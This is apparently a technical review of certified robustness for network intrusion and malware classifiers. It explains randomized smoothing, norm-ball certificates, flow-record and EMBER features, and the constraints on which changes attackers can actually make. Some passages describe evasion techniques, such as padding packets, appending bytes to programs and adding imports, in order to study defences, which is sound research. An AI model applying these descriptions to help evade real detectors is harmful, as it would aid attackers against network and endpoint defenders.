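# Certified robustness for network-flow and malware classifiers: guarantees over the changes an attacker can make

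## Robustness certificates, flow records and malware features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Certified robustness is the branch of machine-learning security that studies certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. Researchers developed most of the theory using photographs. Certificates are also relevant to network intrusion detectors, which sort connections into ordinary and hostile, and to malware detectors, which sort program files into harmless and malicious, because many of their inputs come from attackers who want them misclassified.

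This section concerns evasion, which the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines as altering the input to a deployed model, but not the model itself, so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem. NIST also notes that most defences are empirical. People adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make the same criticism of defences for image classifiers. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers every attack that stays within its stated set of changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but guarantees nothing outside that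 set.

### Certificates and the sets they cover

Write the input as a list of numbers x and the attacker's change as a list δ of the same length. Most certificates cover a norm ball, meaning all inputs x + δ for which the size of δ stays within a fixed radius. A norm is a rule for measuring that size, and three rules are common:

- L0 counts the numbers that changed, however large the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length: square the changes, add them up, take the root.
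- L-infinity is the largest single change.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), L0 is 2, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. An L2 budget can be used on one number or spread over many. Cohen and colleagues estimate that an L2 budget of 1.0 on a photograph is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. An L-infinity budget limits each number separately, and it can be converted to an L2 budget. If each of k numbers may move by up to ε, the L2 length of the whole change is at most ε√k, so changes of up to 0.05 in each of 14 features fit inside an L2 ball of radius 0.19.

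A certificate of this kind is local because it covers only the area around one input. A global property is proved for every possible input, for example that a certain change never turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, a certification method for network traffic, prefer local certificates for two reasons. A global proof does not measure how far a particular connection lies from the classifier's boundary, and engineers complete it before deployment, so it adds no information about traffic that arrives later. However, a rule proved for every input already covers that later traffic and does not need rechecking.

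Verification methods can also be exact or relaxed. An exact verifier determines whether the classifier gives a different answer for any input in a ball of a given radius around the original. A relaxed verifier computes an outer bound on the classifier's possible outputs over that ball. If every output within the bound corresponds to the original answer, the certificate holds. Otherwise the verifier issues no certificate, although the classifier may still be robust. Exact verification takes a lot of computation, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled past neural networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Relaxed verification takes less computation but, as Wang and colleagues point out, someone has to derive a bound for each type of layer, which is awkward in a field where every traffic analyser has its own design.

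Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. Empirical robustness is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks that the testers tried. For the same set of changes, the true robust share lies between the two. Certified accuracy can be too low because a certificate can fail to cover a robust input, and empirical robustness can be too high because the attacks can miss a change that would have worked. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

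### Randomized smoothing

Those figures come from randomized smoothing, a method that needs no knowledge of how the classifier works inside. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote of f's answers on many randomly altered copies of the input. The 2019 version alters each copy by adding Gaussian noise to every number in x, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues certify an input as follows.

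1. Make a small batch of noisy copies, run f on each, and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Make a second, larger batch of n fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards, since those votes selected the winner.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p. The true share of the candidate class, over all the noisy copies one could ever draw, is at least p except with a small error probability α.
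4. If p is one half or less, abstain, which means giving no answer.
5. Otherwise return the class together with the certified radius.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function: it converts a share p into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. A bare majority thus earns almost no radius and a lopsided one earns a multiple of σ. With several classes and a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's share, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the first one when q = 1 − p.

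The proof runs through a worst case. Suppose the attacker moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the certifier has to show that the winning class keeps more than half of the votes. About f the certifier knows one fact only: it gives the winning class on at least a share p of the cloud around x. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, which one loses the most votes when the cloud moves? By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x in the direction of the move. Under this worst classifier the winning share after the move is

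Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change and Φ the normal function itself. The share stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since the real f cannot do worse than the worst case, the certificate follows.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed answer that flips, so nobody can certify a larger set from the votes alone. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same construction with smaller radii. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so the bound can be exact in practice too.

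The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and f on its own may be as fragile as before. The guarantee can be wrong with probability α, usually 0.001, and it rules out a wrong class but not an abstention. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to even, and a smoothed classifier working from a limited number of votes will then often abstain. The vote will also be weak unless f classifies noisy inputs well, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy copies from the start.

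Later work on security data still builds on this 2019 result. Wang and colleagues fit the shape of the noise to each traffic feature. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies the theorem unchanged but adds noise to only some columns. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with ablation, which here means setting randomly chosen groups of features to zero. Gaussian noise is poorly suited to yes/no columns, so a family of methods replaces it with discrete noise.

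### A worked example, and the ceiling set by the votes

Li's base classifier is a large language model that takes a connection's statistics as text. Every vote requires a run of the model, so Li uses only 20 copies to pick the class and 200 to estimate its share of the votes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. If 190 of the 200 copies are classified as malicious, the observed share is 0.95, but the lower confidence bound, which allows for sampling error, is only 0.884. Φ⁻¹(0.884) is about 1.19, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.19, or about 0.30.

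A unanimous vote gives a larger but still limited radius. If the true share were p, the chance of 200 identical votes would be p²⁰⁰. The bound is the value of p at which this chance equals the error level: p²⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.966. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.826 and the radius is about 0.456, the largest any input can get under these settings. Even a classifier that labels everything "malicious", so that no attacker could change its answer, gets a certified radius of only about 0.456.

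| Votes for the winning class | Lower bound p | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 of 200 | just under 0.5 | none (abstains) |
| 190 of 200 | 0.884 | 0.30 |
| 200 of 200 | 0.966 | 0.456 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

In general, the ceiling on the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which rises very slowly with the number of votes n. Multiplying the votes by five hundred roughly doubles it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Answering without certifying took only 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 votes.

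Raising σ increases the largest certifiable radius in proportion, but the added noise destroys more of the information the classifier uses. In the same ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Whether 0.456 is large depends on what the numbers in x represent. If a yes/no column is coded as 0 or 1, flipping it moves the input by 1.0, more than twice the 0.456 ceiling.

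### Flow records

Most intrusion detectors based on machine learning take flow records as input rather than the content of messages. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting these records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share common properties. These properties are traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A metering process reads the packet headers and writes one row of measurements per flow.

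The choice of columns varies. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists eleven that are common to datasets recording one direction of traffic, and fifteen where each direction has its own counters. NetFlow, the format most widely used in real networks, allows many more. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, converted four well-known research datasets to a common set of 53 NetFlow columns, ten of them new columns for timing. A selection gives the flavour:

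| Column | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| PROTOCOL | Code of the protocol, such as 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP | Categorical |
| L4_DST_PORT | Destination port, which usually points to a service (443 for encrypted web pages) | Categorical, though it looks like an integer |
| TCP_FLAGS | Which TCP control signals occurred anywhere in the flow | Several binary values packed into one number |
| IN_PKTS, OUT_PKTS | Packets in each direction | Integer |
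| IN_BYTES, OUT_BYTES | Bytes in each direction | Integer |
| FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS | Length of the flow | Continuous in nature, recorded in whole milliseconds |
| SRC_TO_DST_IAT_AVG | Average gap between packets from the source | Continuous |
| SRC_TO_DST_AVG_THROUGHPUT | Average speed from source to destination | Continuous |

Other datasets encode the same information differently. CIC-IDS-2018, one of the datasets Li uses, has a separate binary column for each TCP flag, such as SYN for opening a connection, FIN for closing it and RST for aborting it.

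Pixels in a photograph all measure the same thing on the same scale, but Wang and colleagues stress that the columns of a flow record have different physical meanings and distributions. Adding a squared difference in port numbers to a squared difference in seconds gives a distance with no obvious meaning. Protocol codes such as 6 (TCP) and 17 (UDP) are only labels, so the difference between them doesn't measure anything. The columns are also linked, since throughput is calculated from bytes and time.

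### EMBER's static features

Malware detectors that work before a program runs rely on static features, which are computed from the file without executing it. They usually analyze portable executable (PE) files, the format of Windows programs. A PE file consists of headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, followed by sections that hold code and data. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) published features from 1.1 million PE files and the code that extracts them. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), many academic works still use EMBER as a benchmark and a standard feature definition.

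An example record in the EMBER paper describes a file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions from Windows libraries. It has a relocation table and lacks debug data, resources and a digital signature. Its code section takes up 3,584 bytes and has an entropy of 6.37, entropy being a measure of how random the bytes look (8 is the maximum, and compressed or encrypted data comes close to it). Version 2 of the format turns such a record into 2,381 numbers. Connors and Sarkar (2022), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, give the sizes of its nine groups:

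| Group | Size | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | 256 | Share of each byte value in the file | Continuous |
| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | Byte values combined with local entropy | Continuous |
| Strings | 104 | Statistics on readable text, such as counts of web addresses | Integer and continuous |
| General information | 10 | File size, numbers of imports and exports, five yes/no flags | Integer and binary |
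| Header | 62 | Timestamp, target machine, version numbers | Integer and categorical |
| Sections | 255 | Sizes, entropies and properties of sections, by name | Mixed, hashed |
| Imports | 1,280 | Libraries and functions that the program calls | Categorical, hashed |
| Exports | 128 | Functions that the file offers to other programs | Categorical, hashed |
| Data directories | 30 | Sizes and addresses of internal tables | Integer |

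Programs can import too many different functions for each to have its own column. EMBER therefore runs each name through a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns it to one of 1,024 bins for functions or 256 for libraries, and the vector holds the bins. Unrelated names can land in the same bin, and they can cancel out because the rule also gives each name a plus or minus sign. Hashed import and export names fill more than half of the vector (1,408 of 2,381 positions).

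The features also differ greatly in scale. Connors and Sarkar found values above 8.5 billion among the general features, while no entry in the byte histogram can exceed 1. A plain L2 distance over the raw vector would depend almost entirely on file and address sizes. Connors and Sarkar rescale the features before training, and a certified radius then depends on the scaling method.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues published the successor, *EMBER2024*, in June 2025. It covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents, and enlarges the feature vector to 2,568 numbers. The additions include 88 features for errors and warnings that arise when software parses the file, and a set on digital signatures, such as whether a certificate is self-signed. Non-PE files fill only the first 696 positions of the vector.

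### Raw bytes

A detector can also skip the features and read the file as a sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The best-known such model is MalConv, a neural network. Anderson and Roth trained it on the files used to build EMBER and compared it with boosted decision trees (many small yes/no trees whose scores add up) trained on the extracted features. With false alarms held below 0.1% of harmless files, MalConv detected 92.2% of the malware and the trees about 93%. The trees took three hours to train, after twenty hours of feature extraction, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics cards.

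A byte in a program takes a value from 0 to 255, as a pixel does, but the value represents a category rather than a quantity. On ordinary PC processors, 116 can encode "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so adjacent values can have opposite effects. Adding small Gaussian noise to such values would not simulate anything an attacker does. Files also vary in length, so there is no fixed list x, and inserting one byte shifts all the bytes after it.

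Certificates for classifiers that read a file's raw bytes tend to cover either a limited number of edits or changes confined to one stretch of the file. They usually rely on ablation, in which the classifier votes on many versions of the file, each with different parts hidden. In Giri and colleagues' comparison of malware defences, all the certified methods on bytes use ablation, against attacks that patch a contiguous stretch of the file or append to it. These certificates bound changes to the file itself, whereas a certificate over EMBER's feature vector bounds changes to numbers computed from the file, and adding a single import can change several of those numbers.

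## Which changes an attacker can make to a flow or a file

An attacker changes the classifier's input indirectly, by editing a program or sending different packets. Researchers call the real objects (files, packet sequences) the problem space, and the vectors a model takes as input the feature space. A certificate should cover every feature vector the attacker can produce by changing the object.

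### From the object to the vector

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this into formal terms. Write φ for the software that extracts the features, so that an object z has the feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to the object, and the classifier receives φ(T(z)). Four kinds of constraint limit T:

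- Available transformations are the edits the attacker has the means to make, for example adding code but never removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a suite of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
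- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives clean-up steps, such as a tool that deletes code which never runs.

The feasible set of an object z is then

F(z) = { φ(T(z)) : T consists of available changes, and T(z) is valid and still works }.

This definition uses only the first two constraints, because a guarantee that relied on plausibility would fail whenever nobody looked at the file. Preprocessing that runs on every input can count as part of φ.

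An attacker limited to a few kinds of change can still evade detection. In experiments on Android malware, Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, which they took from harmless apps. They evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and needed a few minutes per app on average.

### One padded packet

Suppose a flow has ten forward packets (packets from the host that opened the connection) of 100 bytes each, and the attacker pads one to 1,500 bytes.

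| Column | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | 10 | 10 |
| Total forward bytes | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Mean packet size | 100 | 240 |
| Largest packet | 100 | 1,500 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 0 | 420 |

The last figure is the population standard deviation. Nine packets are now 140 bytes below the mean and one is 1,260 bytes above it, so the variance is (9 × 140² + 1,260²)/10 = 176,400 and the standard deviation is 420 bytes.

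If an attacker adds d bytes to one packet in a flow of ten 100-byte packets, the total becomes 1,000 + d, the mean 100 + d/10, the maximum 100 + d and the standard deviation 0.3d. These four columns change in fixed proportions, so the 1,401 combinations reachable with d between 0 and 1,400 all lie on one straight line in the four-dimensional space of the columns.

The attacker can reach points off that line by padding other packets. If the attacker spreads the same 1,400 bytes evenly over all ten packets, the total is still 2,400 and the mean is still 240, but the maximum is only 240 and the standard deviation is 0. The total and packet count therefore determine the mean, but the maximum can be anywhere from 240 to 1,500.

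### Why there is often no way back

Many attacks first look for a change δ to the feature vector x such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. The attacker then needs an object with exactly those features. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that φ usually has no inverse, for two reasons that the padded flow illustrates. Different objects can share one vector, since padding the third packet or the seventh gives the same record. Some vectors also match no object; for example, ten packets with a total of 1,000 bytes cannot have a mean size of 240 bytes.

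To make a program call one more system function, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and add whatever the function depends on, which changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as a separate vector η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η. The same insertion can produce a different η in two different programs, and η can raise or lower the classifier's score. The attacker generally can't calculate η in advance.

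Nobody can list F(z) for a real program, so researchers approximate it with rules about the feature vector, which Pierazzi and colleagues denote by Ω. They prove that if every feasible change satisfies Ω, an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the vector exists within Ω. When that condition holds, certifying that no vector within Ω changes the classifier's answer also rules out every real attack. Rules that are too loose are therefore safe, although they make the proof harder to obtain. If a rule wrongly excludes something an attacker can do, the guarantee does not cover it.

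The converse holds only if the attacker can turn every vector allowed by Ω into a working object, which is a strong condition. Images come close to meeting it, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

### Mutability, structure and relations

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data and sorts the rules that limit changes to the data into three types. Mutability rules determine which columns can change. Structural rules give each column a type and a range of permitted values. The third type covers relations between columns.

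| Type | Flow example | Malware example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | The number of connections can rise but not fall | An attacker can add calls to system functions but not remove them |
| Structure | A packet count is a whole number | A yes/no flag, such as "has debug data", is 0 or 1 |
| Relation | Smallest packet ≤ mean ≤ largest packet | The flags for individual imported functions add up to less than the total import count |

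An attacker can change some features in only one direction. An attack that needs a certain number of connections can open more but not fewer, and a program can add function calls but must keep the ones it needs. For flows, the possible changes also depend largely on who controls each column of the data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) lets the attacker alter 42 of 82 columns, but not those that describe the server's replies.

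Structural rules are the easiest to enforce, since software can round a count or clip a value to its range. Categories need more care because many models use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in exactly one of them. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a flow with 0.5 in a protocol column, or with a 1 in three of them.

Relations between features are harder to capture, and some common rules do so only in part. Zaro re-orders each altered record so that minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. In the padded flow, a record with a maximum of 1,500 and a mean still at 100 would satisfy this rule, even though the true mean is 240. Zaro also measures how often altered records break identities like the one that determines the mean, and repeats the experiment with those identities enforced.

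A stricter approach is to alter a few basic columns and recompute others from them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses five basic columns, which are the packets and bytes in each direction and the duration. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) uses the same five and gives the formulas for the recomputed columns. For example, bytes per second is the sum of forward and backward bytes times 1,000,000, divided by the duration in microseconds. All other columns stay fixed, so they can contradict the altered ones. If the total rises to 2,400 bytes in fewer than 24 packets, the average packet is larger than 100 bytes, but the column for the largest packet may still say 100.

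No formula can repair this from the five columns alone, because the maximum depends on how the bytes are distributed across the packets. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which also allows for recomputing derived columns, therefore describes its procedure as a stress test in feature space and does not assume that a packet trace exists for every altered record. Correlation is also only a rough guide to which features can change independently. *NetDiffuser* (2026) treats the smallest packet length as relatively independent of the mean because the two are only weakly correlated in its data. But if the smallest packet grows and the others stay the same, the mean must also grow.

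### Writing the rules by hand

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a small language for such rules. A numeric expression is a constant, a column, the column's value in the original record, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷. A rule compares two expressions, or requires a column to take one of several listed values, and "and" or "or" can join two rules into one. Because the original value is available, the language can express direction:

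- connections ≥ original connections
- protocol ∈ {6, 17}
- mean packet size = total bytes ÷ packets

An if-then rule needs no special handling, because "if a > 0 then b > 0" is the same as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0".

Each rule translates into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
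| a = b | Absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of a list | Distance to the nearest value on the list |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller penalty |

If the padded record's mean is left at 100, the third rule above gives a penalty of |100 − 240| = 140 in raw units, while "mean ≤ maximum" gives 0. An attack can minimise the total penalty while it searches for a misclassification.

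Simonetto and colleagues tested this on CTU-13, a dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic with 756 columns. They marked 324 columns as immutable and wrote 360 relations, including a limit of 1,500 bytes on packet size. A standard gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, made their neural network misclassify all 389 botnet records, but none of the altered records satisfied these constraints. After a solver repaired the records, all of them satisfied the constraints, but the network classified every one correctly.

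An evolutionary search that handled misclassification, distance and penalty together then succeeded on all 389 records. The earlier attack had failed because the repair step undid it, not because the constraints protected the network. The search succeeded on only 5.4% of the records against a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on the same traffic.

Their rules for Windows malware were far sparser, with 88 immutable columns and seven relations for 24,222 features. They took the immutable columns from Microsoft's description of the file format, and the relations from real files and from variants produced by an earlier attack tool. For 39.3% of the malicious files, the search found feature vectors that evaded detection and obeyed the rules. An attack that ignored the rules found none. However, seven relations can't account for the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues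 describe, so some of those vectors may not correspond to a working program. A certificate based on such a loose list would cover every change an attacker can make, provided that the few rules have no exceptions, but it would be harder to obtain because it would also have to cover impossible changes.

### Mining the rules from data

Writing rules by hand requires an expert for each dataset. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) instead learned them from the records, including those of an old intrusion-detection dataset. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into an attack system that takes structural rules from the column definitions and mines the relations between columns as denial constraints, a tool from database research. A denial constraint is a list of conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of records. For flows, one might be that no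 two records have the same packet count and the same total bytes but different mean packet sizes. This captures part of the arithmetic behind the mean without any division, but it has an effect only where another record has the same packet count and total bytes.

The mining software accepts a relation if no more than 1% of the training data violates it, so that a few malformed records don't exclude a useful relation. CaFA then alters a record within the structural rules and uses a solver to adjust it until it also satisfies the mined relations.

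Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of the mined rules on bank customer records. For completeness, they counted how many genuine test records satisfied every rule. For soundness, they took records that satisfied every rule, changed them to break one of four relations known to hold in this dataset, and counted how often the changed records violated a mined rule.

| Mined constraints | Completeness | Soundness |
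|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the middle setting, which is a sensible compromise for testing attacks but not for a certificate. With 5,000 constraints, 11.7% of genuine records break at least one, so a proof restricted to vectors that obey them all could miss changes an attacker can make. Leaving out a valid constraint only makes the proof harder. A certificate is therefore better built on a few rules that always hold, such as arithmetic identities and format limits, than on thousands that usually hold.

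Mined rules also proved a weak guide to what an attacker can build. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each one by hand to match the vector that CaFA proposed. They evaded the detector with up to about 55% of the pages, but using the mined rules did no better than a version of CaFA that ignored them and changed as few columns as possible. The mining had found coarse rules, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtler ones relating different proportions of links on a page.

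CaFA is also hard to scale because its mining time grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions. The three datasets in its original experiments had 10 to 13 columns. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found that CaFA could not be applied to their datasets, which had too many constraints, so they used attacks built on the hand-written language. CaFA is still used on small tables. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran it on CaFA's original three datasets to keep their altered records valid.

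Researchers disagree about whether constraints alone protect a model. In the 2021 work on learned constraints, attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time once the altered records had to satisfy the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of constraints on that data and reached 87.6%. Together with the CTU-13 result, this suggests that much of the apparent protection came from attacks that handled the constraints badly.

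### How often research respects the constraints

Of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 considered feasibility in some form. Structural rules appeared in 38, mutability in 33 and relations in 28, but only 13 studies covered all three. Fourteen studies used handwritten relations and five extracted them from data. Others relied on generative models, which learn to imitate real records. The review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can violate the constraints. Norms were still the usual measure, and 34 studies used one in the attack's objective. The review excluded attacks that alter the object before feature extraction, so these counts cover only work in feature space.

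Ignoring the constraints can make a classifier look much more vulnerable than it is. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of the records altered by several common attacks on network data were invalid. Restricting the attacks to valid records reduced the measured vulnerability by between 52% and nearly 100% for most of the attacks.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on an intrusion detector based on decision trees, using 1,000 flows. One of the detector's inputs was the connection state, a one-hot field that should hold a single 1 per flow. The attack, which was designed for images, put values as high as 247,739 into the field and left more than 8,000 active entries where there should have been 1,000. It changed the detector's answer for 81.8% of the flows. With rounding and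 a rule allowing only one category per flow, the same attack changed the answer for 42.9%.

Silva and colleagues also discounted the unconstrained results according to how invalid and how distant each altered record was, which cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. This drop does not show that the detector is robust, because a different attack changed its answer for 89.2% of the flows. That attack was designed for tabular data and needed no discount, since it was limited to combinations of categories that occur in real data. On the study's scale from 0 to 100, the detector's worst-case robustness was 73 against unmodified image attacks alone and 13 against attacks suited to tabular data.

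Even the 89.2% may be higher than a real attacker could achieve. The validity checks covered only structure, and the attacks could change the protocol and the connection state, even though the state depends partly on how the other host responds.

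## Where a norm ball and the feasible changes part

Let S be the set of inputs that a certificate covers, and F the attacker's feasible set. The certificate rules out every attack only if S contains all of F. Covering inputs outside F adds no protection, but the certificate holds only if the classifier is stable on those inputs too.

A norm ball of radius R covers every attack if the longest feasible change is shorter than R. For flow records and malware features, the longest feasible change is usually far longer than any radius researchers can certify. Attackers also cannot produce most of the vectors in the ball.

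In deployment, the certified set must also be centred on the altered input, because the detector doesn't receive the original. The set must cover the vectors that an attacker could have changed into the received one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the inverse ball. For a norm ball, it is the same as the set of vectors an attacker could reach from that centre, because distance is the same in both directions, but the two sets differ when changes are one-way. If an attacker can add packets but not remove them, and the detector receives a flow of 14 packets, the original had 14 or fewer, so the certificate must extend downwards from 14.

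### Feasible changes outside the ball

Flipping a yes/no flag coded as 0 or 1 is a change of L2 length 1. Changing a one-hot category turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so its length is √2 (about 1.41). The table lists both lengths and, for each, the smallest noise level σ (rounded up) at which a unanimous vote gives a radius that long.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | σ needed with 200 votes | σ needed with 100,000 votes |
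|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag flips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| One category changes | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Four flags flip | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

At σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of about 0.95, so the certificate does not cover even one flag flip. At that noise level, a radius of 1.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a radius of 1.41 about 900 million.

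Raising σ takes less computation, but the noise then obscures the flags. At σ = 0.55, it pushes a flag past the midpoint between 0 and 1 in about 18% of the copies. With five flags, only about 37% of the copies keep all five on the correct side, so a classifier that relies on flags will not give every copy the same label. Even so, at σ = 1.00, one of Li's language models reached a median radius of 1.826 on a dataset of encrypted traffic, which is enough to cover a flag flip or a category change. Another model, on a different dataset, reached a median of 0.958, just short of a single flip.

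L-infinity and L0 balls also match the feasible changes poorly. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) points out that with yes/no features, the L-infinity distance is 1 after any change, whether it affects one feature or a hundred. A ball of radius less than 1 therefore contains only the original feature values, while a ball of radius 1 contains every possible combination. L0, which counts the changed features, suits yes/no features better but ignores how much a byte total has changed.

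Numbering the categories instead of one-hot encoding them makes the distances shorter but arbitrary. Li does this for a dataset of traffic from smart devices, where neighbouring services on a list of 66 are 1/65, or about 0.015, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.15 then covers the nine services before the true one and the nine after it, but the order of the list is unrelated to how easily an attacker can switch services. Neighbouring protocols in the same data, which has three, are 0.5 apart, just beyond 0.456, the largest radius certifiable with 200 votes at σ = 0.25.

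Some feasible changes have no practical upper limit. Anyone can append data to a Windows program without affecting how it runs, and each added byte increases the file-size feature. An attacker who knows the certified radius can append enough data to exceed it.

Attack traffic also varies widely without anyone trying to evade detection. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note that attacks with the same purpose can have very different flow statistics. They trained a small neural network to be stable within 0.1 of each training flow, on features scaled from 0 to 1, and verified that it was. They then measured its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On traffic from another dataset, it scored 0.58, compared with about 0.56 for the same kind of neural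 network without robust training. Stability in the balls around the training flows hardly helped with the variation between computer networks.

An altered input outside the original's ball can receive a certificate of its own. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certified radius measures the distance to an input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this on photographs, using changes that were large in L2 but hard to see. In one example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered photograph and certified it at radius 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an input is unaltered.

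A change outside the ball doesn't necessarily fool the classifier, though. Flood and colleagues searched for altered database attacks that would evade one of their detectors. They found none by flipping TCP flags alone, and delaying packets worked best. For that detector, leaving flag flips out of a certificate would have mattered less than leaving out long delays.

### Impossible and unreachable vectors inside the ball

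A two-second flow of ten 100-byte packets might come from a dataset whose duration column runs from 0 to 120 seconds and whose packet-size columns run from 0 to 1,500 bytes, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.456 around this flow includes a record with a duration of −50 seconds, one with a mean packet size of 300 bytes but a largest packet of 100 bytes, and one with a TCP flag of 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. No packet sequence can produce any of these records, but a certificate for the ball holds only if the classifier labels all of them correctly.

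When every feature is a yes/no flag, a ball of radius below 1 contains exactly one valid vector, the original. Any classifier, however fragile, gives a single answer on that vector, so a certificate for the ball rules out no real attack. The certificate can still be hard to obtain, because it must also cover the fractional vectors in the ball, which no real input can produce. *StratDef* (2022), which proposes a defence for malware detectors, rounds the fractional features produced by its attacks to 0 or 1. It then tests each vector again, because rounding can undo the changes that altered the detector's answer.

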